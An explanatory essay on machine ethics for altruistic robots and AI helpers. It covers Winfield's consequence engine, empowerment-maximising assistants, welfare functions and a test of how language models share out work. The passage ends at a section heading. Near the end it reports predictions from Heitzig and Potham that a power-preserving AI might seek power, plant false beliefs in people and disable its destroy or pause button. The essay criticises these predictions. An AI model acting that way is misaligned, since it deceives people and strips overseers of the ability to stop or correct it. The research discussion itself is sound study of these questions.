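# How machines that act for the good of others can be guided by social norms instead of fixed utility functions

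## What is an altruistic machine, and what is a social norm?

An altruistic machine is a robot or AI agent built to act for the good of others, sometimes in ways that set back its own task or damage its hardware. Examples include rescue robots, care robots, programs that distribute emergency aid and software agents that act for a single person. How such machines should behave is a question for machine ethics, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes as a field that tries to implement moral decision-making in computers and robots.

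In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) imagines a person who is not looking where they are going and is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A nearby robot has four possible next actions. Two of them, standing still and turning left, are safe for the robot. If the robot can predict both its own path and the person's, it can also move into the person's path and collide with them before they reach the hole. The collision is not good for either of them, but it is better than letting the person fall.

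### Altruism as behaviour

Whether the collision counts as altruism depends on how the word is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) gives the usual meaning as behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. A broader use covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive. A mother bear who risks her life to protect her cubs is altruistic in the broad sense, whether or not she acts for their sake.

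Designers of machines can work only with the broad sense of "altruistic". They can specify what a robot does when someone approaches a hole, but nobody knows how to give it a desire for that person's good, or how to check that it has one. Allen and colleagues accept this limit and call the engineering task "artificial morality", meaning ways of getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. Winfield similarly told the magazine Elektor that his own robots, unlike adult humans, cannot choose whether to behave ethically, because their behaviour is hard-wired. Calling a machine "altruistic" therefore describes its conduct and purpose, and implies nothing about whether it has feelings.

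The encyclopedia's distinction between altruism and strong altruism can also be applied to machines. An act is altruistic in the strong sense if the agent does it despite recognizing that it involves some loss of the agent's own well-being. Altruism in general does not require such a loss. For example, a sick man who phones the box office so that someone else can use his theatre ticket gives up nothing. A robot may have no well-being to lose, so the nearest equivalent of strong altruism is a machine that helps others even when doing so delays its task, drains its battery or damages its body. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that sometimes compromises its own safety to prevent harm. A care robot that calls an ambulance while charging is more like the man with the ticket, because it gives up nothing to help.

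Altruism is also narrower than morality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a mother keeps quiet about her adult son's affairs because she thinks it is not her place to interfere, even though she believes her advice would benefit him. Her restraint is moral but not altruistic. A machine that only promoted what it calculated to be people's good would lack this restraint. Like any benefactor, it could also be wrong about what benefits someone.

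### The user and everyone else

Every act of help involves at least the machine and its user, the person on whose behalf it acts. It usually also affects other people, called third parties. Suppose the robot by the hole is carrying its user's shopping home. The walker is then a third party, and the robot has to put the shopping at risk to save them. Allen and colleagues ask whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to change the setting. If the owner can change it, a stranger's safety depends on a preference the stranger doesn't know about.

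A duty to help everybody can also conflict with what a robot's user wants. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor considers the consequences of the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Robots that people bought to serve them might have to roam the world preventing harm to others. A robot assistant might block many of its user's plans, because plans tend to carry some risk.

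Even when no one else is involved, being able to judge what is good for a person does not give a machine the right to decide for them. Moor gives the example of a robot that is competent to choose someone's next meal, but the person would probably, and justifiably, prefer to choose it themselves. He is more hopeful about disaster relief. He calls the human effort to distribute aid in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina "dangerously incompetent" and thinks robots might one day do the job faster and more fairly, which would require them to decide whom to help first.

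### Putting numbers on outcomes

One way to make such decisions is with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A machine seldom knows for certain what its action will bring about, so it multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The total is the expected utility of the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine takes action *a*, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The machine takes the action with the highest sum.

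In the case of the hole, Winfield's robot scores the predicted danger to itself and to the person from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), with 4 for a collision. Let the utility of an outcome be minus the sum of the two scores. Suppose that if the robot stands still, the person has a 0.9 chance of falling in and a 0.1 chance of looking up in time. Suppose also that if the robot tries to intercept, it has a 0.8 chance of arriving in time, in which case the two collide, and a 0.2 chance of arriving too late to touch the person.

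EU(stand still) = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9

EU(intercept) = 0.8 × (−4 − 4) + 0.2 × (−10) = −8.4

Intercepting scores only slightly better than standing still, because the sum counts danger to the robot as heavily as danger to the person. If the robot's score is multiplied by a weight *w*, the expected utility of intercepting becomes −(5.2 + 3.2*w*). When *w* is 0, the total is −5.2, well above the −9 for standing still, and the robot goes to help. When *w* rises above about 1.19, the total falls below −9 and the robot leaves the person at risk. Measurements of the street can't determine the right value of *w*. In a fixed utility function, the designers set it in advance, along with every other number, and nobody revises it in use.

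Engineers have a practical reason to like this approach. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield describes his robot's ethics as consequentialist, which means that it judges actions by their results. A simulator can estimate results, and he finds it much harder to see how one would build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. However, Allen and colleagues argue that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so some key ethical principles seem to be beyond effective computation. A working utility function can therefore include only some consequences, and where to set the limit is one more choice that the designers make on everybody's behalf.

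### What makes a rule a social norm

Most people on a pavement would shout or grab the walker's arm without doing any such sums, and they would think badly of a bystander who just watched. They are following a social norm. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) defines a social norm as a directive to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and enough of them demand that the others follow it too.

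The demand separates a norm from a habit. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the practice does not depend on whether one expects others to do the same. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses this kind of dependence as a test for social norms. She notes that people use umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do, and that some Jews keep the dietary laws whether or not other Jews keep them. Someone who follows a social norm, by contrast, does so partly because they expect others to conform (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think people ought to conform (a normative expectation).

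One of the two kinds of expectation is easier for a robot to learn than the other. A camera can record how often people stop to help, but it can't directly record what they believe their neighbours approve of. Those beliefs can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would.

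A norm can also exist without showing in people's behaviour. The same entry describes the Ik, a starving people of hunters and gatherers who went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share what they caught. An observer would have seen almost no sharing, but the Ik would have had little reason to hide unless a norm of sharing was still in force. On a strict reading of the two conditions, the norm had lapsed because too few people followed it, so the definition is better treated as a working test than as final.

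A norm is also different from a law, although some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, are both. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) notes that norms can influence behaviour without anyone writing them down. Norms are harder to change on purpose than laws, which legislators can amend on a chosen date.

Social norms are also different from moral truths. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) contrasts the statements "Many people find deception to be unethical" and "Lying is unethical". The first is a claim about what people think, and no number of such claims can support a moral conclusion without a moral premise. Even a machine's perfect record of a town's norms would describe only what the town expects, which might include discrimination against women or minorities.

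Norms can also conflict. The norm of helping requires the robot to stop the walker, but the norm against knocking strangers over requires it to keep its distance. Rosero and colleagues note that the usual solution is to follow the more important norm and break the other, so even a good decision involves a violation that people may hold against the robot.

### Kinds of ethical machine

Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is Asimov's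 fictional robots. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the main example. Moor thought robot ethics should aim for explicit agents, because implicit agency is too low a target and full agency is too high for now.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that one machine can be of several kinds. Winfield's rescue robot, for example, is hard to classify. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, called it "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in a formal sense. In a 2025 talk, he called its trials, to the best of his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. The earlier description fits Moor's definition better,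 because the robot applies a hard-wired rule to predicted outcomes in one kind of situation and does not resolve conflicts of principle across many. Scholars still argue over Moor's scheme. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Moor's categories leave open how a machine gets its ethics. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In top-down design, engineers encode an ethical theory in software, and the machine uses it to rank its options. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from experience. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) describes an agent that explores courses of action and learns from rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. (Winfield's 2025 talk swaps the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up".) For the robot by the hole,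 a top-down engineer would write a rule about preventing falls and specify what outranks it, while a bottom-up engineer would let the robot practise thousands of encounters in simulation and reward the good ones.

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen and colleagues describe known weaknesses in both routes. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all. Learning resembles the moral development of children, which does not reliably produce moral adults. Engineers may prefer to treat ethics as a set of hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, and soft constraints, which it may stretch to serve other goals. Such a machine behaves inoffensively as long as it meets only situations that fit the constraints its designers foresaw.

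The choice between top-down and bottom-up design is separate from the choice between a utility function and social norms. Designers can write a utility function by hand or fit one to data. Similarly, they can write down a community's norms for the machine to apply, which is rule-based ethics, or have the machine infer them from examples of human behaviour and judgement, which is learned ethics.

The builders of the robot by the hole therefore face three questions. How should it weigh the walker's welfare against the user's welfare, its own hardware and anyone else in the way? Should it follow written rules or learn how to act? And if it knocks down someone who had already seen the hole, who has to explain that to them and bear the consequences?

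## How can a robot help someone by predicting what will happen to them?

A robot can stop a walker from falling into a hole only if it predicts the fall in time. The robot that Winfield and colleagues built in 2014 predicts outcomes with a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out possible actions before the robot performs one. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot on its own. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said the engine contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and of anyone nearby, and an exact copy of the real controller.

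### One cycle of the consequence engine

At the start of each half-second cycle, a tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and the person, and the engine sets up its simulation to match. The engine simulates each possible action ten seconds into the future, one at a time, and records what happens to the robot and to the person. An evaluator then scores each predicted outcome for danger to the robot and to the person, on Winfield's scale of 0 to 10. Once every action has its scores, a layer of "safety/ethical logic" determines which actions the controller should favor.

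The simulator's speed limits how many actions the robot can consider. It runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 30 actions of ten seconds each. Winfield and colleagues had the robot consider driving to each point on a 6 by 5 grid, which covered one square metre around the hole and the robot's destination.

The engine predicts the person's path more crudely, by assuming they will keep moving in a straight line at their current speed. This is never quite right, but each cycle starts from updated positions, so the errors don't build up, and they shrink as the robot gets closer.

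### What the designers decide when they choose the numbers

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four actions. The last two columns below give the sum of the robot's score and the person's, first with the published score of 4 for a collision and then with a score of 6.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Sum | Sum if a collision scores 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
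| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ahead right (collision) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rule in the 2014 paper puts the person first. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person, which here is the collision, at 4 against 10. In his 2025 talk, Winfield described the chosen action as the one with the "lowest combined outcome values". Minimising the sum of the person's and robot's scores also leads to the collision, at 8 against 10, so the published scores are not enough to tell the two rules apart.

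The two rules can lead to different actions when the scores change. Suppose the designers decide that collisions are more serious, because both the robot and the pedestrians it meets are fragile, and raise the collision score from 4 to 6 for each. Under the rule that minimises the sum, a collision now scores 12 and standing still scores 10, so the robot lets the person fall into the hole, even though the designers raised the scores partly to protect frail people from knocks. Under the rule that puts the person first, the robot compares the person's scores, which are 6 for a collision and 10 for a fall, and still intervenes.

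If a collision scores *c* for each party, a robot following the sum rule intervenes only when 2*c* is less than 10, so *c* must be below 5, while a robot following the person-first rule intervenes whenever *c* is below 10. The designers set *c*, just as they set the weight *w* on the robot's own danger, and Winfield and colleagues offer 4 only as an intermediate value for a low-speed collision.

Putting the person first also has drawbacks. The rule selects an action that would wreck the robot (a score of 10) even if it only lowers the person's danger from 1 to 0. A rescue robot could therefore destroy itself to prevent a minor injury, such as a bruise, and be unable to help the next person.

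The table also reflects less obvious decisions. It has no probabilities, so a collision that might happen counts the same as a certain one. It has no column for the user, whose shopping arrives late or broken. It treats going into the hole as bad for everybody, including a worker who means to climb in.

The physical robot applied the person-first rule indirectly, through a weighted sum it calculated for each action. As Dennis, Fisher and Winfield explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the sum combined how close the action brought the robot to its destination, whether it put the robot or a person in danger, and how close it took the robot to the people. The robot then took the action with the highest total. In effect, it had a fixed utility function, with weights the designers chose so that danger to a person overrode the other factors.

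### The trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It could not detect the hole, drove straight towards it, and swerved around anything in its path. The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi.

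With no one else in the arena, the robot steered around the hole every time. When the proxy human was there, the robot left its route, drove into the proxy's path and then continued to its destination. This saved the proxy in every run, but only because the proxy's own obstacle avoidance turned it aside just before the two collided, and a person looking at a phone might not swerve.

The team then added a second proxy human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. The paper reports that the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%. The blog post by Winfield and colleagues gives the counts: the robot saved only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

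In those 14 runs the robot had time to save one of the two proxies. It started towards one, but half a second later the engine ranked the other rescue higher, so the robot turned round. It lost so much time turning back and forth that it reached neither. The engine starts afresh in each cycle, which keeps prediction errors small but also causes this "dithering", because the engine keeps no record of what the robot was doing before. When the robot did succeed, it was usually because random differences in where and when the robots started had put one proxy clearly in danger first.

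### What commitment would change

The robot could avoid indecision by keeping to its first choice. Both proxies headed for the hole throughout, so a robot that stuck with either one would probably have saved it in most of the 14 failed runs, and could then have tried to save the other. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, call this remedy "just as bad" because it replaces indecision with "uni-decision", but that seems too harsh for this experiment.

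Committing to one rescue does harm when the situation changes, for example if the first walker looks up and stops while the second keeps going. In fast-changing simulated worlds, agents that reconsider at every opportunity do better than agents that always finish what they started, and in static worlds the reverse is true. As a compromise, the robot could switch only when the other rescue scores better by some margin, so that a clear change would turn it around but a near-tie would not. The designers would have to choose the margin.

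Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two proxies because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should settle it. However, a robot can commit to saving one person without a rule about whose life matters more. A reader of their blog post quoted a solution from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and then sticks to its choice. This treats the two people equally, as leaving out the rule did, and probably saves one of them. Without a rule, the robot let both proxies fall in 14 runs.

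### Proving that the robot follows its rule

Trials show only what a robot did in the runs observed. Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the engine so that it could be analysed by a model checker, a program that examines every possible run. Their version replaces the weighted sum with a strict priority order. It keeps only the actions best for humans, then picks from those the ones best for the robot. The model checker proved that if the selected action leaves a human in the hole, every other available action does too.

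Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole. In a simple test world of 5 by 5 squares, one of the two simulated people fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move, made before anyone was in danger, took it to the corner nearest its destination, which left the hole between it and that person. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it could not rule out a move that would leave the robot unable to help later. Dennis and colleagues also point out that their strict order of priorities makes no exception for severe damage to the robot and treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. The proof shows that the machine applies its priorities correctly, not that the priorities are right or that the simulator predicts well.

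*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) addressed some of these limits using humanoid robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that this later version samples some of the possible actions, whereas the e-puck worked through a whole grid. In the full design, the evaluator can also have the system search again for better options. For instance, if opening a door would hit someone, the robot can consider warning them first. Another module explains the robot's choices in words, so the robot can tell a person that it stopped them because the room ahead was dangerous.

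Vanderelst and Winfield would like the robot to predict people's goals as well as their movements. Someone running down a corridor with a package may be heading for a particular room. If that room is dangerous, a robot that has inferred the goal can step in earlier than one that only projects the person's path in a straight line. Vanderelst and Winfield call a general model of human behaviour "a daunting challenge", but they expect models for one setting, such as a factory floor, to be easier.

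### Helping without knowing the goal

Any robot that predicts harm without knowing what the person wants will have trouble with the worker who means to climb into the hole. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tried to avoid this problem by training a helper to give another agent, the "leader", as many options as possible, whatever the leader's goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

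The approach relies on the fact that people with very different goals often need the same things. An open door is useful to almost anyone who might want something on the other side. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best plan for most possible goals keeps more options open. The result doesn't guarantee that this is true for any particular person's goal.

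Their simplest measure, discrete choice, counts the states that the leader could be in after *n* steps. A second measure, entropic choice, also takes account of how likely each state is:

EC = −Σ P(s) × log P(s)

The sum is over the leader's possible states *s* after *n* steps, and P(s) is the probability of each. This quantity is the entropy of the leader's future, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. For example, if the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four squares, the count is 4 and the entropy is 2 bits. If one square has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the count is still 4, but the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A third measure, immediate choice, is the entropy of the leader's next action alone, which is much quicker to compute.

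The helper learns to maximise the leader's choice over time:

Σ γᵗ × C(sₜ)

Here C(sₜ) is the leader's choice at time *t*, by any of the three measures, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later choice. For entropic choice, the calculation holds the helper's actions fixed, because otherwise the helper could raise its reward just by moving about and making the scene more varied. The reward is still a fixed utility function, although it scores a person's options rather than their injuries.

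### The door and the dead end

In the first test, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper receives no reward for the apple. When it looks far enough ahead and gives enough weight to the leader's later options (a high enough γ), it learns to stand on the switch, and the leader gets the apple. With a short horizon and a low γ, it never learns to do this, because the options beyond the door are too far away to affect what it learns.

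In the second test, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader needs no help, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. When γ is high, the helper does this if its horizon is long, but blocks the entrance to the corridor if its horizon is short. The leader has few places to go inside the corridor, so the helper raises the leader's measured choice by keeping it away from the apple.

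Similarly, a person at the bottom of the hole in the pavement can reach very few places. A choice-maximising robot would therefore have a reason to keep a careless walker out, without needing a danger score, and the same reason to keep out the worker.

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long horizon and a high γ, which worked in both tests. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, was harder to tune. With it, the robot opened the door only at horizons of two to five steps and kept the corridor clear only at horizons of one or two, so only a two-step horizon passed both tests.

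### How choice compares with knowing the goal

Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared their helpers with supervised helpers trained on the leader's actual reward. In a foraging game, where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the choice-maximising helper was about as useful as the supervised one. In a game of tag, where three helpers shielded the leader from pursuers, the leader was caught less often with choice-maximising helpers than with supervised ones. The researchers suggest this is because the amount of choice changes at every step, while the supervised helpers learned mainly from the rare moments of capture.

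The third comparison is closer to allocating aid. At each step, a helper receives one unit of each of three resources and shares them between two consumers, who each dislike a different one. When the helper shared at random, a consumer's attempt to use a resource failed 33.6% of the time. The supervised helper reduced this to 8.1%, and a helper that maximised entropic choice did about as well, at 7.9%.

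These are good results for a machine with no information about anyone's goals, but the games suited the method, because the leader in foraging and tag does better with more freedom of movement. The researchers also calculated the leader's choice in those two games directly from the leader's program, whereas a robot helping a person would have to estimate the person's choice by watching them.

### Later work on options and control

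Entropic choice would give a high score to a passenger on a bus that turns at random, because the passenger could end up in many places, even though they have no control over which. Several later projects have therefore used empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a way to estimate empowerment in more complex settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated human scored 91 when paired with the paper's helper, 69 with a helper that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the human's reward, and 5 with one that used Assistance via Empowerment.

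The Berkeley and Princeton team also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person a certain average level of success. The proof assumes that every state of the world is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, but real goals are not spread evenly. The researchers give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised the family's options might work against that decision. They add that changing a single sign in the assistant's objective would produce a machine that minimises someone's options.

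*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. Its assistant learns to complete only the stretch of text that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a small blind test with 18 programmers and two programming problems, 78% said they would rather use it than an ordinary assistant. The programmers accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the ordinary assistant's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

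All these helpers serve one user, and helping that user can harm someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a bystander in 400 randomly generated grid worlds where an assistant could move boxes to help its user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left the bystander with less control over their future than a randomly acting assistant would. This happened in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

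The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred its user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of worlds, often by freezing them whenever they moved near the user. One that maximised its user's empowerment did so in 27%. Yang and colleagues think this is because the empowerment calculation already treats the bystander as someone who moves about unpredictably, so the assistant gains less by stopping them. Neither assistant gave the bystander's interests any weight, so the lower rate is a by-product of the calculation.

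When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, the bystander gained control in 52% of the worlds where the user-only version had taken it away, with no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations, which requires a rule for combining the power of many people.

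## How should the machine weigh the welfare of several people?

To make an assistant serve a user and a bystander equally, Yang and colleagues added the two people's empowerment together. Addition is only one rule for combining what happens to several people, and economists call any such rule a social welfare function. Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that it is typically a function of everyone's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), which gives a whole outcome one value. A machine with this function can rank its options even when each option is best for a different person.

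### Three rules and one afternoon of battery

Suppose a flood has cut off two households, and a relief robot has one afternoon of battery left for carrying water. One household is near the depot, and the other is up a damaged road, so each trip there takes much longer. The robot can choose among three plans. We use the days of water each household ends up with as a proxy for its welfare.

| Plan | Near household | Far household | Total | Worse-off household | Average, reduced for inequality |
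|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near | 20 | 4 | **24** | 4 | 8 |
| Mixed | 14 | 8 | 22 | 8 | **9.5** |
| Mostly far | 9 | 9 | 18 | **9** | 9 |

A robot that follows the utilitarian rule of maximizing total welfare chooses the "mostly near" plan. It spends each minute where that minute does the most good, but people who take a long time to reach may wait indefinitely.

The rule is less harsh if the numbers measure welfare properly, because a household's first days of water do it far more good than its last. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the days of water, the mixed plan has the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by the sum of people's lifetime well-being, after applying a strictly increasing and strictly concave function (a curve that always rises but gets flatter) to each person's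 well-being. Utilitarians can already accept that a day of water does the far household more good, but prioritarians also hold that the same amount of good matters more when it goes to someone who has little.

A robot that follows maximin chooses "mostly far", because this rule gives "absolute priority to the worst-off", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes it. The near household then gets five fewer days of water than under the mixed plan, and the far household gets one more. The robot would make the same choice if the far household gained only an hour. Lumer, in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, objects that a rule close to maximin ignores how the better-off fare. The objection matters most for a helper with little time, which could spend all of it on one person whom it can barely help.

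The last column multiplies the average by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything. For the mixed plan, the average is 11 and the Gini coefficient is about 0.14, which gives 9.5. With two households, the result is always three quarters of the worse-off household's water plus one quarter of the other's. The robot therefore accepts a smaller total to help the far household, unless the near household would lose more than three times what the far one gains. Pouring water away to make the households equal never raises the score, because both weights are positive. A weakness of this rule is that the weights depend only on rank. A household with 99 days of water counts three times as much as its neighbour with 100, although neither needs help.

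### How language models share things out

Designers might hope that a capable AI model would balance people's interests sensibly without a formula. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models by having each one hand out a long series of questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like being offered paid work. The researchers scored each of the 20 models by multiplying equality, measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the workload, by efficiency, measured as correct answers per unit of cost.

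Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly utilitarian, but that description is generous. All 20 models shared the work less equally than random assignment would have, and they gained little efficiency in return. A simple rule that picked from the most productive recipients reached an efficiency of 122, while the most efficient model reached 69. On the combined score, random assignment (27.6) beat 15 of the 20 models. The highest score, 36.5, came from a rule that gave each question to whoever had received the fewest, and the best model scored 30.1.

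The models' choices were also unstable. Limiting the length of their answers made them favour efficiency more, and adding threats or temptations to the prompt made them share more equally. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but a model needs an explicit rule for fairness if the length of its answer changes how it divides things.

### A formula that protects people with few options

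Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham derive such a rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They measure people's power to attain goals instead of their welfare. Like the choice-maximising helpers, their robot doesn't know what anyone actually wants. It works from a set of goals that people might have and a model of how they would act if they had them. For each person and each goal, it calculates C, the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for delay. The rest of the objective has four parts:

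Individual power: I = log₂ Σ C^z, summed over the person's possible goals

Group power now: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−xI), summed over people

Long-term group power: L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−yPₜ))^r], summed over future times *t*

Choice of action: probability of *a* ∝ 2^(bQ(a)), where Q(a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L′)]

E stands for the average over possible futures, and L′ is the long-term group power in the state that follows the action. The designers choose the values of the other letters. A *z* above 1 gives more weight to goals that a person can attain reliably, so two certain options count for more than two with even odds. The positive numbers *x*, *y* and *r* set how strongly the robot avoids inequality between people, inequality between moments, and uncertainty. As before, γ discounts the future. *b* sets how consistently the robot picks the top-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham advise against picking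 it every time, because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

If a person can surely attain any one of *k* goals, and delay is ignored, then I = log₂ k. Someone with 8 attainable goals has 3 bits of power, someone with 2 has 1 bit, and each doubling adds a bit. The formula allows any *x* above 0. With *x* = 1, the term for each person is simply 1/k, so for these two people:

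P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) ≈ 0.68

If the robot doubles the first person's goals to 16:

P = −log₂(1/16 + 1/2) ≈ 0.83

If it doubles the second person's goals to 4:

P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/4) ≈ 1.42

Each action gives one person one extra bit, so a robot that added up bits would rate the actions equally. Under this formula, helping the person with fewer options raises the group's power by almost five times as much.

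Heitzig and Potham listed conditions (axioms) that a fair measure should meet and proved that only formulas of this shape meet them. Three of the axioms matter most here.

- **Anonymity:** P depends on how much power people have, and never on who has it. Swapping the two people above leaves P at 0.68.
- **Inequality aversion:** Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger. If the first person gives up one bit and the second gains one, both have 4 goals and P rises to 1. The number of attainable goals, added over both people, has fallen from 10 to 8.
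- **Limited trade-off:** Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Suppose two people have 2 goals each, so that P = 0. If one of them drops to a single goal, that person's term alone is 1, and P stays below 0 however many goals the other gains.

The other axioms, together with either inequality aversion or limited trade-off, determine the formula's shape, so a designer who accepts them only has to choose *x*. When *x* is close to 0, the robot ranks ordinary outcomes almost as if it were adding up everyone's bits. When *x* is very large, it behaves almost like maximin. At *x* = 3, gains to seven other people who start with one bit each cannot make up for one person's loss of their last bit. At *x* = 10, the same is true of gains to 1,023 such people. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that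 individuals have some minimal rights. A relief robot with a high *x*, like one that follows maximin, could neglect a whole town to preserve one person's last choice.

The formula also gives odd results when the number of people changes. Adding a third person with 4 goals lowers P from 0.68 to 0.19, although nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems, which philosophers study as population ethics, when the approach is used on a very large scale.

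The robot will usually divide something equally between two people, unless doubling one person's share would far more than double the benefit. If half a course of medicine cures nobody, for example, one person should get the full course.

### What a robot with this objective might do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the robot's behaviour in several small models, and some of the results are reassuring. The robot limits the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. It also checks instructions before acting on them. For example, if a person makes mistakes 10% of the time and cares slightly less about later results than immediate ones, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. The researchers also expect it to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, because people plan around what they expect others to do.

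Other predictions are more worrying:

- **Inadvertent power seeking:** A robot that does research for people may make discoveries that only it can understand. It would then gain more power than the people it was trying to help.
- **Manipulating expectations:** Where accurate beliefs about one another would lead people into a bad outcome, the robot might give them false ones. For example, it could tell each farmer in a drought that all the others are saving water, so that each decides to save water too.
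- **Resisting destruction:** The robot will usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It may also disable the pause button. In one simulation, where its help was worth 10 bits, it left the pause button working only if it expected someone to press it less than about one time in eleven.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak because the formula itself is in doubt. A person whom the robot has deceived, or who can no longer switch it off, has lost a kind of power that the formula may not capture. Heitzig and Potham do suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another diverge from the robot's own model.

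The paper is theoretical and reports no trials with robots or people, leaving testing to a companion paper. It proves the results about menus, confirmation and buttons for simplified cases, but does not formally analyze the predictions about power seeking and manipulation.

### The case for favouring the user

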